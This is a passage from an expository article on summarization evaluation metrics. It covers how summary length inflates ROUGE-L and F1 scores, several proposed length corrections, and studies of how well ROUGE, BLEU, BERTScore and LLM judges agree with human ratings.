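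The guarantee for ROUGE-L's own settings is also limited to one reference at a time. Suppose two summarizers each write ten words for each of two articles, whose references have 10 and 20 words. The first summarizer's *L* is 5 on the first article and 2 on the second, while the second summarizer's is 2 and 6. The first has higher average recall (0.30 to 0.25) and F1 (0.32 to 0.30), but the second has higher average precision (0.40 to 0.35). Each matched word adds 0.1 to precision on either article, but it adds 0.1 to recall on the first article and only 0.05 on the second. Fixing the candidates' length therefore guarantees that recall, precision and F1 rank systems in the same order only if the references are all the same length too.

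## How large the length effect is on real summaries, and how to correct for it

Sun and colleagues measured how F1 changes with length on the CNN and Daily Mail news collection by running four summarizers at many different lengths:

- Lead copies full sentences from the start of the article.
- Random picks full sentences at random.
- TextRank picks the sentences that have the most in common with the rest of the article.
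- Pointer-Generator is a neural network that writes its own sentences but can copy words from the article.

The three summarizers that copy sentences produced summaries of 50 to 300 words, and the neural network went up to about 150. For all four, recall rose with length and precision fell, while F1 rose steeply at first and then slowly declined. No summarizer improved its F1 by going past 100 words. Below 100 words, where most neural summarizers of the time operated, the F1 curves cross, so one summarizer can overtake another just by writing more.

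Random selection involves no skill, yet its F1 rose from 0.245 at 43 words to 0.296 at 85, about five points on a 0–100 scale. *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (Liu, Fabbri and colleagues, 2022) gives an average of 55 words for the human summaries in this collection. At that reference length, a random extract has about 12 matching words when it is 43 words long and 21 when it is 85, so roughly 21% of the extra words match. By the F1/2 rule, an F1 of 0.245 rises when more than about 12% of the extra words match.

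Sun and colleagues measured ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2, not ROUGE-L. On whole-text ROUGE-L, which gives less credit for reordered facts, the peak may come earlier.

The length effect also appears when texts are compared by meaning. Sun and colleagues also used five methods that turn a text into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, to measure how close each Lead summary was to its reference. With all five, similarity rose with length up to about 100 words and then leveled off or fell slightly.

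### ROUGE-L on headlines

Schumann and colleagues provide direct evidence on ROUGE-L, though for headlines of about eight words. They compared a baseline that copies the first words of a sentence with two versions of their own summarizer, which searches for the selection of words that reads most fluently and stays closest to the sentence's meaning. One version learned fluency from articles and the other from headlines.

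| Method | ROUGE-L at about 8 words | At about 10 words | At about 15 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| First words of the sentence | 20.03 | 21.29 | 22.43 |
| Search, trained on articles | 21.29 | 22.21 | 22.66 |
| Search, trained on headlines | 24.19 | 24.91 | 23.89 |

The two weaker methods' scores kept rising up to 15 words, but the best method's score peaked at about 10. This fits the F1/2 rule, under which a higher score is harder to raise. By a rough calculation from the averages, about 10% of the words the best method added between 10 and 15 words extended the match, but raising its score required more than 12%. For the first-words baseline, 13% of the added words extended the match, and the threshold was about 11%. So extra length helps weak summarizers more than strong ones and narrows the gap between them.

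Length also explains some of the published progress on this task. Two neural systems that wrote about 15 words scored 20.11 and 22.14 on ROUGE-L. Both beat the eight-word version of the baseline, which scored 20.03, but not the 15-word version.

### Separating length from quality

A longer summary may score higher because it is better, so Guo and Vosoughi (2023), in *Length Does Matter*, tried to separate the effect of length from that of quality. They had three neural models (BART, Longformer and T5) summarize news stories, WikiHow instructions and Reddit posts, and scored the results with 14 metrics. To avoid confusing a summary's length with the length of its source, they sorted the texts into 100 groups by article length and reference length and compared summaries within each group.

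They then repeated the measurements after shuffling the summaries, pairing each one with the reference for a different article. A long summary can't benefit from covering its own article well when the reference is about another, so any remaining advantage has to come from accidental matches.

The table shows how much the predicted score changes, in points out of 100, when a summary's length rises by ten percentiles. BERTScore compares words by their embeddings instead of their spelling.

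| Metric | News | News, shuffled | WikiHow | WikiHow, shuffled | Reddit | Reddit, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.39 | 0.18 | 1.17 | 0.61 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.72 | 0.46 | 1.43 | 0.86 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| BLEU | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| BERTScore | 0.27 | −0.42 | 0.26 | −1.05 | −1.10 | −1.12 |

Going from the shortest tenth of summaries to the longest takes nine of these steps, which add up to about 3.5 points of ROUGE-L on news and 10.5 on WikiHow. The best models in Grusky's comparison were only about half a point apart. On Reddit posts the effect is much smaller, and its direction before shuffling was not the same for all three models.

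About half of the ROUGE-L length effect survives shuffling on news and WikiHow, so a summary can gain ROUGE-L from length without being more relevant. Shuffling also lowers the scores, and a low F1 is easier to raise, so this result doesn't show that half the effect is bias and half is quality. The half that disappears isn't necessarily due to quality, and Guo and Vosoughi acknowledge that unknown factors may contribute.

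The effect of length on BLEU nearly disappears on shuffled news, probably because unrelated stories share few multi-word sequences. BERTScore falls as length increases on all three shuffled collections, so changing metrics can reverse the direction of the length effect.

### Summaries by language models

Most of the systems in these studies wrote summaries of fewer than 100 words, and in that range extra length tends to raise F1. A language model with no length limit can easily write more than 100 words, and then a shorter summary may score higher.

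Aly and colleagues came closest to an experiment on the length effect by testing prompts with and without a length limit. On the Newsroom collection, where reference summaries average 26 words, they asked six models for a one-sentence summary and for "a concise summary" with no limit. All six scored 2.3 to 5.5 ROUGE-L points higher with the one-sentence prompt. On CNN and Daily Mail stories, where references average 52 words, a two-sentence limit raised the scores of four models and slightly lowered those of two.

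The choice of prompt also changed which model ranked first. The table shows ROUGE-L for the two models in this topic's opening example, which used their scores on the last prompt.

| Request | Llama-2-70b-chat | Mistral-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Concise and comprehensive summary | 18.39 | **24.35** |
| Direct and concise abstract | **25.29** | 24.08 |
| Up to three sentences | 24.03 | **24.53** |
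| Up to two sentences | **25.08** | 23.85 |
| Extractive summary in two sentences | **24.56** | 23.51 |

Llama's ROUGE-L rose by almost seven points between the first prompt and the two-sentence limit, while its BERTScore rose only from 87.21 to 87.72. Length is the likely cause, since BERTScore's precision rose and its recall fell, as expected with a shorter text. But the prompt's wording matters too, because the request for an abstract had no sentence limit and gave Llama its best ROUGE-L. These models are several generations old, and newer ones may write more or less by default, but the arithmetic of F1 applies to them too.

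### Dividing by a random summarizer's score

Sun and colleagues proposed correcting for length by adjusting the scores instead of the summaries. They divided each summarizer's F1 by the F1 of random sentence selection at the same average length. A result of 1.40 means that the summarizer scores 40% higher than random selection at that length.

They rejected two simpler corrections. Dividing by the number of words makes little sense when F1 rises and then falls with length. A penalty for departing from the reference's length, like BLEU's, assumes that the reference length is ideal, which they considered a strong assumption.

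They applied the correction to 16 summarizers whose output averaged 43 to 85 words. These are seven of them, in order of ROUGE-1 F1:

| Summarizer | Average words | F1 | Random F1 at that length | F1 divided by random F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom-up | 55 | 0.412 | 0.272 | 1.517 |
| Latent extractive | 82 | 0.409 | 0.296 | 1.384 |
| Lead-3 | 85 | 0.401 | 0.296 | 1.351 |
| Pointer-Generator with coverage | 62 | 0.392 | 0.280 | 1.403 |
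| TextRank, longer | 71 | 0.363 | 0.288 | 1.259 |
| Latent compressed | 43 | 0.362 | 0.245 | 1.473 |
| TextRank, shorter | 50 | 0.345 | 0.259 | 1.331 |

Lead-3, which copies the first three sentences, had long outscored neural summarizers. On plain F1 it beats the Pointer-Generator with coverage (a version trained not to repeat itself), 0.401 to 0.392. After the correction it loses, 1.351 to 1.403, and drops from fourth to eleventh among the 16 systems. The latent compressed system, which selects sentences as the latent extractive one does and then shortens them, changes rank the most, rising from a tie for 13th to third. Compression seems to do harm on plain F1, but the corrected scores suggest that it helps.

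The bottom-up system stays near the top either way, and its summaries are 30 words shorter, so length can't explain its lead over Lead-3.

The correction isn't neutral, though. The two TextRank entries come from the same program run with different length limits, yet the one with the shorter limit has a clearly better corrected score. That may be because the program takes its best sentences first. Sun and colleagues note that a short summarizer can more easily beat random selection by a large percentage.

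The ranking also depends on whether one divides by the random score or subtracts it. Lead-3 ranks eleventh with division but seventh with subtraction, where its margin over the next two is only about 0.001. Pointer-Generator with coverage still beats Lead-3 with subtraction, 0.112 to 0.105, so that result is more robust than Lead-3's exact rank.

Across the 16 systems, the rank correlation between score and length fell from 0.50 to 0.21 after the correction, and to −0.12 with a variant that cuts the random summary off at an exact length. The correction weakens the link with length, but we can't tell from these figures whether it should, because good summarizers might have good reasons to write longer summaries.

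### Length as part of quality

A longer summary can give the reader more facts, so correcting for length may remove credit it deserves. A small human evaluation by Sun and colleagues supports this objection. Workers rated six systems' summaries of 60 news articles, and the average informativeness rating had a correlation of 0.96 with average summary length.

In a follow-up test, workers rated Lead summaries with four length limits. The average rating rose steadily, from 4.13 out of 7 with a limit of 50 words to 5.22 with a limit of 110. Ratings for verbosity showed no clear pattern, so the workers don't seem to have minded the extra words at these lengths.

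Sun and colleagues concluded that human ratings need a length correction too, so they divided each system's ratings by the informativeness rating of a Lead summary of the same length. This almost reversed the ranking for informativeness, with a rank correlation of −0.83 between the original and corrected rankings. The system that readers had rated least informative, with summaries of 31 words, ranked first after the correction. It may well convey the most per word, but its summaries would still tell a reader less about the article than the other systems' summaries would.

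Plain F1 can hide the same trade-off. Liu and colleagues broke each reference into separate facts and had people check which facts each summary contained. Summaries from the GSum system averaged 78 words and included 44% of the facts, while those from GLOBAL averaged 56 words and included 36%. Their ROUGE-1 F1 scores were almost equal, at 45.5 and 45.2, even though a reader short of time might prefer GLOBAL and one who wants detail might prefer GSum.

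On the other hand, people may prefer longer summaries for reasons unrelated to what they cover. Liu and colleagues asked workers to rate the output of 12 summarizers in three ways, and compared the average ratings with average length:

| What the workers compared the summary with | Correlation of rating with length |
|---|---|
| The article | 0.88 |
| Nothing (they saw only the summaries) | 0.83 |
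| The reference summary | −0.55 |

Workers who hadn't seen the article couldn't judge which summary covered it better, yet they favored longer summaries almost as strongly as workers who had seen it. Ratings made with and without the article had a correlation of 0.93. So a high correlation between length and human ratings, such as the 0.96 in the smaller study, is weaker evidence than it seems that longer summaries are better. But length doesn't fully explain these preferences. Summaries by GPT-3 and BART both averaged 69.5 words, and workers who had the article rated GPT-3's higher, 3.76 to 3.52 out of 5.

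The negative correlation in the last row isn't neutral evidence either. All 12 systems' summaries were longer on average than the references, and a rater who treats a short reference as the standard has reason to mark down anything beyond it.

Whether to correct for length depends on who decides the length. If a phone notification has room for 30 words, systems should be compared at equal length, because how well they write 80-word summaries is irrelevant. If the system chooses the length, the evaluation should include how well it chooses. Sun and colleagues cite earlier research in which people wanted different lengths for different kinds of questions. Guo and Vosoughi accept that longer summaries may be preferable in law and medicine, where completeness matters more.

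### Predicting the effect of length

Guo and Vosoughi designed a correction that works for any metric. They trained a Bayesian network, a statistical model that here works much like a large table of average scores for each combination of summarizer, article length, reference length and summary length. For each summary, it predicts one score at the summary's actual length and another at the reference's length. The difference between the predictions is the estimated effect of length, and the correction removes a share of it, called α:

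adjusted score = score × (1 − α × (prediction at actual length − prediction at reference length) / prediction at actual length)

Suppose a summary scores 33, and the predicted scores are 30 at its actual length and 27 at the reference's length. Length then accounts for 10% of the predicted score. The adjusted score is 29.7 with α = 1 and 32.2 with α = 1/4.

To test the adjustment, they ranked 14 summarizers by each metric and compared each ranking with one based on human ratings of coherence (how well the sentences fit together). The table gives Kendall's tau, with the best-performing α for each method that uses one. Linear regression makes the same adjustment but predicts scores with a straight-line formula.

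| Metric | Unadjusted | Bayesian network | Linear regression | Divided by random score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.23 |
| BLEU | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.25 |

None of the three corrections helped ROUGE-L. A tau of 0.12 for 14 systems means that the metric ranks about 51 of the 91 pairs of systems in the same order as the human ratings and 40 in the opposite order, which is barely better than chance. Length evidently wasn't the main reason for this weak agreement.

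The Bayesian network improved most of the 14 metrics. METEOR, which matches words by their stems as well as their exact forms, improved the most, from 0.30 to 0.61. But the network made ROUGE-1 worse, and linear regression did better on both ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2.

Even the gains may be overstated, because Guo and Vosoughi tried nine values of α and reported the one with the best average result on the same human ratings, which cover only 100 articles. Coherence is also an odd target for a length correction, since a coherent summary can omit important content. A test against ratings of content would be more relevant to ROUGE.

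### Controlling length before scoring

Adjusting scores for length afterward requires assumptions about how a summary would have scored at another length. Comparing summaries of equal length avoids those assumptions, but the researcher has to obtain such summaries.

The easiest way to correct for length is to cut every summary at the same point, as the DUC evaluations did. This is fair if developers know the limit in advance. Schumann and colleagues set their summarizer to write 13 words for the DUC 2004 data because the official 75-character limit falls at about that point. It is much less fair to cut a 100-word summary to 50 words when its writer expected to use all 100, because important facts may come in the second half.

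Asking a language model for a certain length is often not enough. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, asked four models with downloadable weights to summarize 200 science articles from the Guardian in a tenth of their length. They counted how many first drafts came within 10% of the target:

| Model | First drafts within 10% of the target length |
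|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 60% |
| Qwen3-235B | 50% |
| Kimi-K2 | 20% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 7% |

They controlled length with a program that counted the words in each summary, sent the model the difference from the target, and prompted it to revise. The program allowed up to 100 attempts per article. Only 4 of the 800 summaries failed to reach the target range, and those were within 17% of the target. Controlling length this way reduced how often LLM judges preferred the longer summary, from 74% of comparisons to 57%.

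This revision loop would work equally well before a ROUGE comparison, and it avoids cutting sentences in half. The models date from 2025, so newer ones may need fewer revisions. One drawback is that the results describe each model combined with the loop, and people may not use the models that way.

Researchers can also control the length of the references. *Blind to the Human Touch* limits human summaries to 95 to 105 words because a longer text could raise its score by duplicating parts of the reference. But results at that length may not carry over to other lengths.

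Schumann and colleagues recommend reporting every system's average summary length and comparing only systems in the same length bracket. This is the easiest remedy because it needs no new summaries, and it was enough to show that progress on headlines had been inflated. It works less well when each bracket contains only one or two systems. Two systems with the same average length can also distribute their words differently across articles, which can affect their ROUGE-L because it is an average of individual scores.

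### Short references for long summaries

Testing a summarizer at several lengths would avoid having to pick one length. Shapira and colleagues tested whether a single set of references could be used at every length. They used the DUC data from 2001 and 2002, which has references at four lengths and assessors' judgments of how much of the reference content each system covered. At each output length, they measured the correlation between ROUGE recall and the assessors' scores across systems, then averaged the correlations.

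On the 2001 data, with three references per text, ROUGE-L's correlation was 0.87 when the references and summaries had matching lengths. It was 0.88 when the 50-word references were used for summaries of every length, including 400 words, and 0.83 when only the 400-word references were used. On the 2002 data, with a single reference per text, the correlation was 0.85 with the 50-word references and 0.77 with references of matching length. Short references probably work because their writers had to keep only the most important facts, which a good summary of any length should include.

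But references can be too short. Ten-word references gave nearly the same ROUGE-L result as matching ones when there were two per text, but they lowered the ROUGE-2 correlation by 0.10.

With this method, we can plot a summarizer's recall against the length of its summaries and see how much each extra block of text adds. One DUC system covered less of the 50-word references in 400 words than several others did in 200. Shapira and colleagues suggest that its developers might reasonably limit its summaries to 200 words, since further text added little.

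The correlations compare systems only at the same output length, so they don't justify ranking one system's 50-word summaries against another's 400-word summaries. Recall would favor the longer ones almost automatically. F1 would favor the shorter ones when the reference is 50 words long, because a 400-word candidate can't score above about 0.22 against it. The study also covers only 14 systems from 2001 and 10 from 2002, all much older than neural summarizers.

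### Building length into the metric

Foland (2025), in *An Automated Length-Aware Quality Metric for Summarization*, proposed a score called NOIR that needs no reference. It compares the summary with the source text and weighs the meaning it keeps against the length it saves:

NOIR = ln(summary length / source length) / ln(similarity)

Similarity measures how close the embeddings of the two texts are, and is normally between 0 and 1. A higher NOIR is better. A summary half as long as its source with a similarity of 0.86 scores 4.6, and so does one a quarter as long with a similarity of 0.74. Each time the length is halved, similarity can therefore fall by the same percentage without lowering the score.

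That rate doesn't suit every reader, and it can produce odd results at the extremes. The average NOIR in Foland's tests was 4.55. A single word taken from a 300-word text would beat that average with a similarity of only 0.29, which a well-chosen topic word might reach.

Foland's evidence that people agree with the NOIR score is also weak. One person ranked 15 summaries, and the ranking's correlation with NOIR was 0.36, below the roughly 0.5 needed for statistical significance with so few items.

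*SMART* (Amplayo, Liu and colleagues, 2022) addresses a different problem with length. ROUGE agrees less with human rankings of systems when the summaries are longer. The paper's metric matches sentences instead of words and gives partial credit for similar ones. It did better than ROUGE on long summaries, but sentence matching alone doesn't explain the improvement, because the average correlation with human ratings was −0.13 when the metric compared summaries only with the references and not with the source article.

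Liu and colleagues recommend scoring length separately from other aspects of quality instead of combining them into one score. A reader can then see that GSum covers more facts and GLOBAL uses fewer words, and choose between them. Word count alone doesn't distinguish a summary that is long because it contains many facts from one that repeats itself. *ConCISE* (2025) describes a metric for that purpose, designed for language models' answers. It uses a model to shorten the text and remove unneeded words, and penalizes the redundancy it finds.

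## How often metrics agree with one another and with people

To test a metric, researchers collect human ratings of summaries from several systems, score the same summaries with the metric, and compare the two rankings. They usually measure agreement with Kendall's tau. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.60 means that the metric and the people rank 80% of pairs in the same order, while guessing would give a tau near 0.

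### Ranking systems and ranking single summaries

*A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2021) distinguishes two ways to measure how well a metric agrees with human ratings. A *system-level* correlation averages each system's metric scores and human ratings over all the articles, then compares the two system rankings. A *summary-level* correlation compares the rankings for each article separately, then averages the results.

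A metric can do well on one and badly on the other. Suppose systems A, B and C each summarize three articles, and people prefer A to B and B to C every time. A metric gives these scores:

| | A | B | C | Metric's order | Tau with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 1 | 50 | 20 | 30 | A, C, B | 0.33 |
| Article 2 | 20 | 40 | 30 | B, C, A | −0.33 |
| Article 3 | 41 | 45 | 15 | B, A, C | 0.33 |
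| Average score | 37 | 35 | 25 | A, B, C | 1 |

The metric gets every article at least partly wrong, so its summary-level correlation is only 0.11. Its system-level correlation is still perfect because its mistakes cancel out in the averages. For example, A's 30-point lead over B on the first article outweighs B's leads of 20 and 4 points on the other two. On real news summaries, Deutsch and colleagues found that ROUGE-1's correlation with human ratings was about 0.6 at the system level and 0.3 at the summary level.

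A metric that ranks systems well over thousands of articles may still be a poor way to choose between two summaries of one article. Averaging doesn't remove an error that always favors the same system, such as extra credit for one that writes longer summaries.

### ROUGE-L, BLEU and word error rate on translations

Lin and Och ran an early test of this kind on the output of eight systems that translated from Chinese, in 919 segments. People had rated the translations for adequacy (how much of the meaning a translation keeps) and fluency (how well it reads). The table gives Pearson's correlations, which measure how close two sets of scores come to a straight-line relationship, with 95% confidence intervals. Words are lowercased and stemmed for adequacy and in their original form for fluency, because most metrics did best that way.

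| Metric | Adequacy | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.92 (0.90 to 0.94) | 0.83 (0.77 to 0.88) |
| BLEU | 0.82 (0.78 to 0.85) | 0.86 (0.81 to 0.90) |
| Position-independent word error rate | 0.72 (0.68 to 0.76) | 0.79 (0.74 to 0.85) |
| Word error rate | 0.48 (0.42 to 0.54) | 0.69 (0.62 to 0.75) |

ROUGE-L was clearly better than BLEU at predicting adequacy, and BLEU was slightly better at predicting fluency, though the intervals overlap. BLEU's correlation with adequacy fell from 0.91 with single words only to 0.82 with runs of up to four words and 0.72 with runs of up to twelve. Word error rate came last on both adequacy and fluency. Lin and Och attribute this to its penalty for small changes in word position, and the version that ignores word order did better, which supports their explanation.

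The intervals are surprisingly narrow for a comparison of only eight systems. Lin and Och calculated them by randomly resampling the 919 segments while keeping the same eight systems, so the intervals don't account for how the result might change with other systems.

Deutsch and colleagues later used summaries to measure how much this matters. They split the systems and articles in half, calculated a 95% interval for the system-level correlation from one half, and checked whether it contained the correlation in the other half. When they resampled only the articles, it did so 58% to 70% of the time, depending on the collection. Resampling both systems and articles raised this to 82% to 98%. By that standard, ROUGE-L's lead over BLEU on adequacy is less certain than it looks.

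### Wide intervals on news summaries

Much of the later evidence on summaries comes from one set of human ratings. In *SummEval*, Fabbri and Kryściński (2020) compared 14 metrics on the output of 23 neural summarizers for the CNN and Daily Mail collection, and gathered ratings from experts and crowd workers. For 100 articles, the experts rated the summaries' coherence, fluency, relevance, and consistency with the article. Most metrics had a low correlation with coherence and a weak or moderate one with relevance.

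Deutsch and colleagues (2021) calculated how precise such correlations are. For ROUGE-2 and the SummEval relevance ratings, which cover 16 systems, the 95% interval for system-level tau runs from −0.09 to 0.84. ROUGE-2 could therefore order anywhere from 9% to 54% of system pairs differently from people, though Deutsch and colleagues think the true figure is probably not at either extreme. On data from the 2008 Text Analysis Conference, the successor to DUC, which cover 58 systems, the interval was 0.49 to 0.74, or about 13% to 26% of pairs ordered differently from people.

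With intervals this wide, one metric can have a higher correlation than another purely by chance. To check, Deutsch and colleagues randomly swapped the two metrics' scores for individual summaries, repeated this many times, and counted how often the difference in correlation was as large as the real one. In some settings, BERTScore and QAEval had significantly higher correlations than ROUGE. QAEval generates questions from the reference and checks whether the summary answers them. None of the other metrics was consistently better than every version of ROUGE.

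ROUGE agreed more closely with people on REALSumm, another set of ratings for the same news collection. REALSumm comes from *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization* (2020) and includes 25 systems. Its ratings measure how much of the reference's content a summary covers, whereas SummEval's relevance ratings are overall judgments on a five-point scale. The REALSumm summaries were also easier to rank because the researchers had picked them to span a wide range of metric scores.

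### Systems with similar scores

A correlation over all systems includes many easy pairs, such as a strong recent system and a weak old one. Researchers usually need a metric to tell whether a new system is better than the best existing ones, which is harder.

Peyrard argued in 2019 that metrics that worked on the DUC systems do less well on high-performing ones. *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization* tested this by dropping the systems with the lowest human ratings, a few at a time. On the 2008 conference data and on a mixed set of news summarizers, the correlations between metrics and human ratings fell as fewer systems remained, and some became negative.

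The pattern had exceptions. Among news summarizers that copy sentences from the article, ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L all did better on the top systems than on the full set. Among summarizers that write their own sentences, ROUGE-2's correlation stayed high throughout.

Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, looked at systems with similar scores. They surveyed recent papers and found that the average reported improvement on the CNN and Daily Mail collection was 0.5 ROUGE-1 points. They then calculated tau using only pairs of systems whose scores differed by no more than that.

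| Human ratings | Tau, all pairs | Tau, pairs within 0.5 ROUGE-1 points |
|---|---|---|
| SummEval | 0.45 | 0.08 |
| REALSumm | 0.73 | 0.00 |

Across all pairs of systems, ROUGE-1 agrees with human judgments about 73% of the time on SummEval and 87% on REALSumm. When two systems' scores differ by only as much as researchers typically report, agreement is close to chance.

However, this result is based on few comparisons. The 16 SummEval systems form 120 pairs, of which 24 (about a fifth) are within half a point. A tau of 0.08 means that 13 of these pairs are in the same order as in the human ratings and 11 are in the opposite order, so reordering one pair would move tau to 0 or 0.17. Deutsch and colleagues caution that there are few pairs and perhaps too few human ratings to tell similar systems apart.

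They also measured how steady the human ratings are by using them to rank the systems on two random samples of articles. The two rankings had a tau of at most about 0.80 to 0.85, so some of the disagreement on close pairs must come from the human ratings and not from ROUGE.

Metric scores are much steadier on the whole test set of 11,490 articles. Rankings from two random samples of that size were almost identical, while rankings from samples of 100 articles agreed with a tau of about 0.6 to 0.8. A half-point lead on the full test set is therefore usually a real difference in ROUGE, but it is very weak evidence of which system people would prefer.

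BERTScore has the same weakness to a lesser degree. Its tau on SummEval was 0.77 over all pairs and 0.42 over the closest fifth of pairs. Deutsch and colleagues don't conclude that years of rising ROUGE scores were meaningless. A gap of five or ten points usually identifies the better system, so many small gains can add up to a real improvement even if some of them are illusory.

### Rankings that change with the reference

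*References Matter* showed that the order of systems also depends on whose summary is the reference. It tested the 16 rated systems and four language models on SummEval, which has 11 human summaries for each article. The table shows tau between rankings from different random draws of one reference per article. BLEURT is a language model trained to predict human ratings.

| Metric | Average tau | Lowest | Highest |
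|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.38 | −0.27 | 0.82 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.51 | −0.06 | 0.87 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.62 | 0.04 | 0.92 |
| BERTScore | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.95 |
| BLEURT | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.98 |

Changing the references reverses the order of about 19% of system pairs on average with ROUGE-L and about 31% with BLEU. In the worst cases, two sets of references produce almost unrelated rankings, even though the systems' summaries are the same.

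More references make the rankings steadier. When ROUGE is taken as the highest score over several references, it needs five to ten references to be as steady as BERTScore is with one. Averaging the scores works better, and with more than three references, averaged ROUGE-L was steadier than BERTScore with the same number. This is another reason to follow Lin's advice to average scores for summaries, but most collections have only one reference per article.

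A steady ranking isn't necessarily correct. For example, a metric that counted the letters in a summary would give the same ranking with every reference. BLEURT was the steadiest metric in the table, but with a single reference it typically correlated less strongly than ROUGE with human ratings of individual summaries.

*References Matter* also includes a small test in which four language models wrote one-sentence summaries of 48 texts in 12 genres. For each text, three annotators chose the best and worst of nine summaries, four by the models and five by people. The overlap scores use all five human summaries as references, and bold marks the best result in each column.

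| Model | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | BLEU | Chosen as best | Chosen as worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | **47.02** | 34.23 | 21.33 | 11% | 12% |
| Claude 3.5 | 44.99 | 34.51 | 20.85 | **17%** | **3%** |
| Qwen 2.5 | 44.01 | 34.20 | 22.90 | 16% | 12% |
| Llama 3 | 43.51 | **35.34** | **24.65** | 12% | 20% |

Llama 3 ranks first on ROUGE-L and BLEU but last on ROUGE-1, and the annotators chose its summaries as the worst more often than any other model's. ROUGE-L and BLEU put three of the six pairs of models in the same order and three in the opposite order, which gives a Kendall's tau of 0.

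The ROUGE-L scores are all within about one point, so the order could easily change with a different set of texts. When the same four models wrote headlines of up to 75 characters for the DUC 2004 articles, ROUGE-1, ROUGE-L and BLEU all ranked them Claude, GPT-4o, Qwen, Llama. The ROUGE-L scores for the headlines ranged from 32.79 to 41.73, with at least two points between each model and the next. The length limit may also have helped the metrics agree. As with human ratings, the metrics agreed with each other only when the systems' scores were far apart.

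On the 48 texts, the metrics correlated weakly or not at all with human ratings at the summary level, and less than they did for the older systems in SummEval. Using more reference summaries raised the correlations on SummEval but not on the language models' summaries.

### News, science, government and patents

Most of this evidence comes from news. *LLM-ReSum* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 automatic metrics with human ratings in seven collections from five fields. It also tested LLM judges, including a majority vote by three models. The table gives Kendall's tau with the human ratings, and an asterisk marks statistical significance at the 5% level.

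| Collection | Quality rated | ROUGE-L | BLEU | Vote of three LLM judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News (SummEval) | Accuracy | 0.55* | −0.21 | 0.84* |
| News (CNN and Daily Mail, one system) | Accuracy | 0.30* | 0.07 | 0.65* |
| News (XSum, one system) | Accuracy | −0.02 | −0.11* | 0.62* |
| Reddit posts | Accuracy | 0.24* | −0.02* | 0.29* |
| Scientific papers | Accuracy | 0.39 | −0.61* | 0.40 |
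| Government reports | Accuracy | −0.06 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Government reports | Coverage | 0.55* | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Patents | Accuracy | 0.60 | −0.80 | 0.60 |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that overlap metrics correlate weakly or negatively with human judgments. That describes BLEU well, but ROUGE-L correlates moderately with human judgments of accuracy on SummEval and of coverage on government reports, where the LLM judges' vote was no better than guessing. The LLM judges did much better on news and generally struggled with the longest documents.

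The rows report different kinds of test. Two of the news collections contain summaries from only one system each, so their correlations can't show how well a metric ranks systems. They compare the scores of summaries of different articles, and some articles may be easier to match than others.

Patents may be an exception to the weak results, but the data cover 30 patents and six summarizers, and none of the patent correlations is statistically significant. The apparent exception is strongest for ROUGE-1, which has a tau of 0.80 with accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to the need for exact terms in legal writing, where a synonym can change the scope of a claim. But BLEU also rewards exact terms, and its tau is −0.80.

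It is also unclear how well these figures apply to the usual comparison with a human-written summary. Nguyen and colleagues describe their approach as reference-free and say that patent summarizers got high ROUGE scores for copying long passages. Both statements suggest that the overlap metrics compared each summary with the source document. If so, a high score shows that a summary reuses the document's wording, which a person writing a summary may well avoid.

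### ROUGE-L and an LLM judge

*Preserving What Matters* (Fahimi, Pottanigari and colleagues, 2026) compared which of five models ranked first under ROUGE-L and under an LLM judge. The judge scored each summary from 1 to 10 for faithfulness, completeness, understandability and freedom from invented content, and the researchers averaged the four scores. One set of documents was financial, and the other was government reports and bills. The models first summarized each document separately with no length limit, then wrote one summary of under 100 words for each group of related documents.

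| Documents | Task | Best on ROUGE-L | Best according to the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial | Separate summaries | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (0.111) | GPT-4.1-mini (9.40) |
| Government | Separate summaries | Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.228) | GPT-4.1-mini (9.44) |
| Financial | Group summary | GPT-4.1-mini (0.085) | Internal-L (6.81) |
| Government | Group summary | GPT-4.1-mini (0.119) | Internal-L (6.69) |

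In all four settings, the model with the highest ROUGE-L score was not the judge's top choice. An appendix to the paper lists Claude as the ROUGE-L leader for separate summaries and doesn't mention Gemini, but the judge chose neither model.

ROUGE-L and the judge disagreed in all four cases, but this could easily happen by chance. Two unrelated metrics that each selected one of five models at random would disagree all four times with a probability of 41%. The result is therefore good evidence that ROUGE-L and the judge are not interchangeable, but not that they tend to give high scores to opposite kinds of summary.

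The judge also had only very slight preferences among the separate summaries. GPT-4.1-mini led the next model by 0.08 points on financial documents and 0.07 on government documents. Fahimi and colleagues call this *saturation*, meaning that nearly every summary scores close to the maximum.

The winner was much clearer for the group summaries. Internal-L, an in-house model at ServiceNow, Fahimi and colleagues' employer, led by more than a point on both sets of documents. It also broke the 100-word limit most often.

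A group summary that ran over the length limit could plausibly have scored higher because it had room for more details. The judge compared each group summary with two single-document summaries joined together, about 450 to 600 words in all. Fahimi and colleagues read 30 low-scoring group summaries and found that the judge often treated a missing detail as a fabrication.

But the data don't show that exceeding the word limit caused the high scores. When Fahimi and colleagues replaced the prompt with one that had no word limit, the judge's top score fell from 6.69 to 5.80 on government documents and from 6.82 to 5.76 on financial ones. The new prompt also asked for a different kind of summary, written for service agents, so the drop doesn't rule out an effect of length either.

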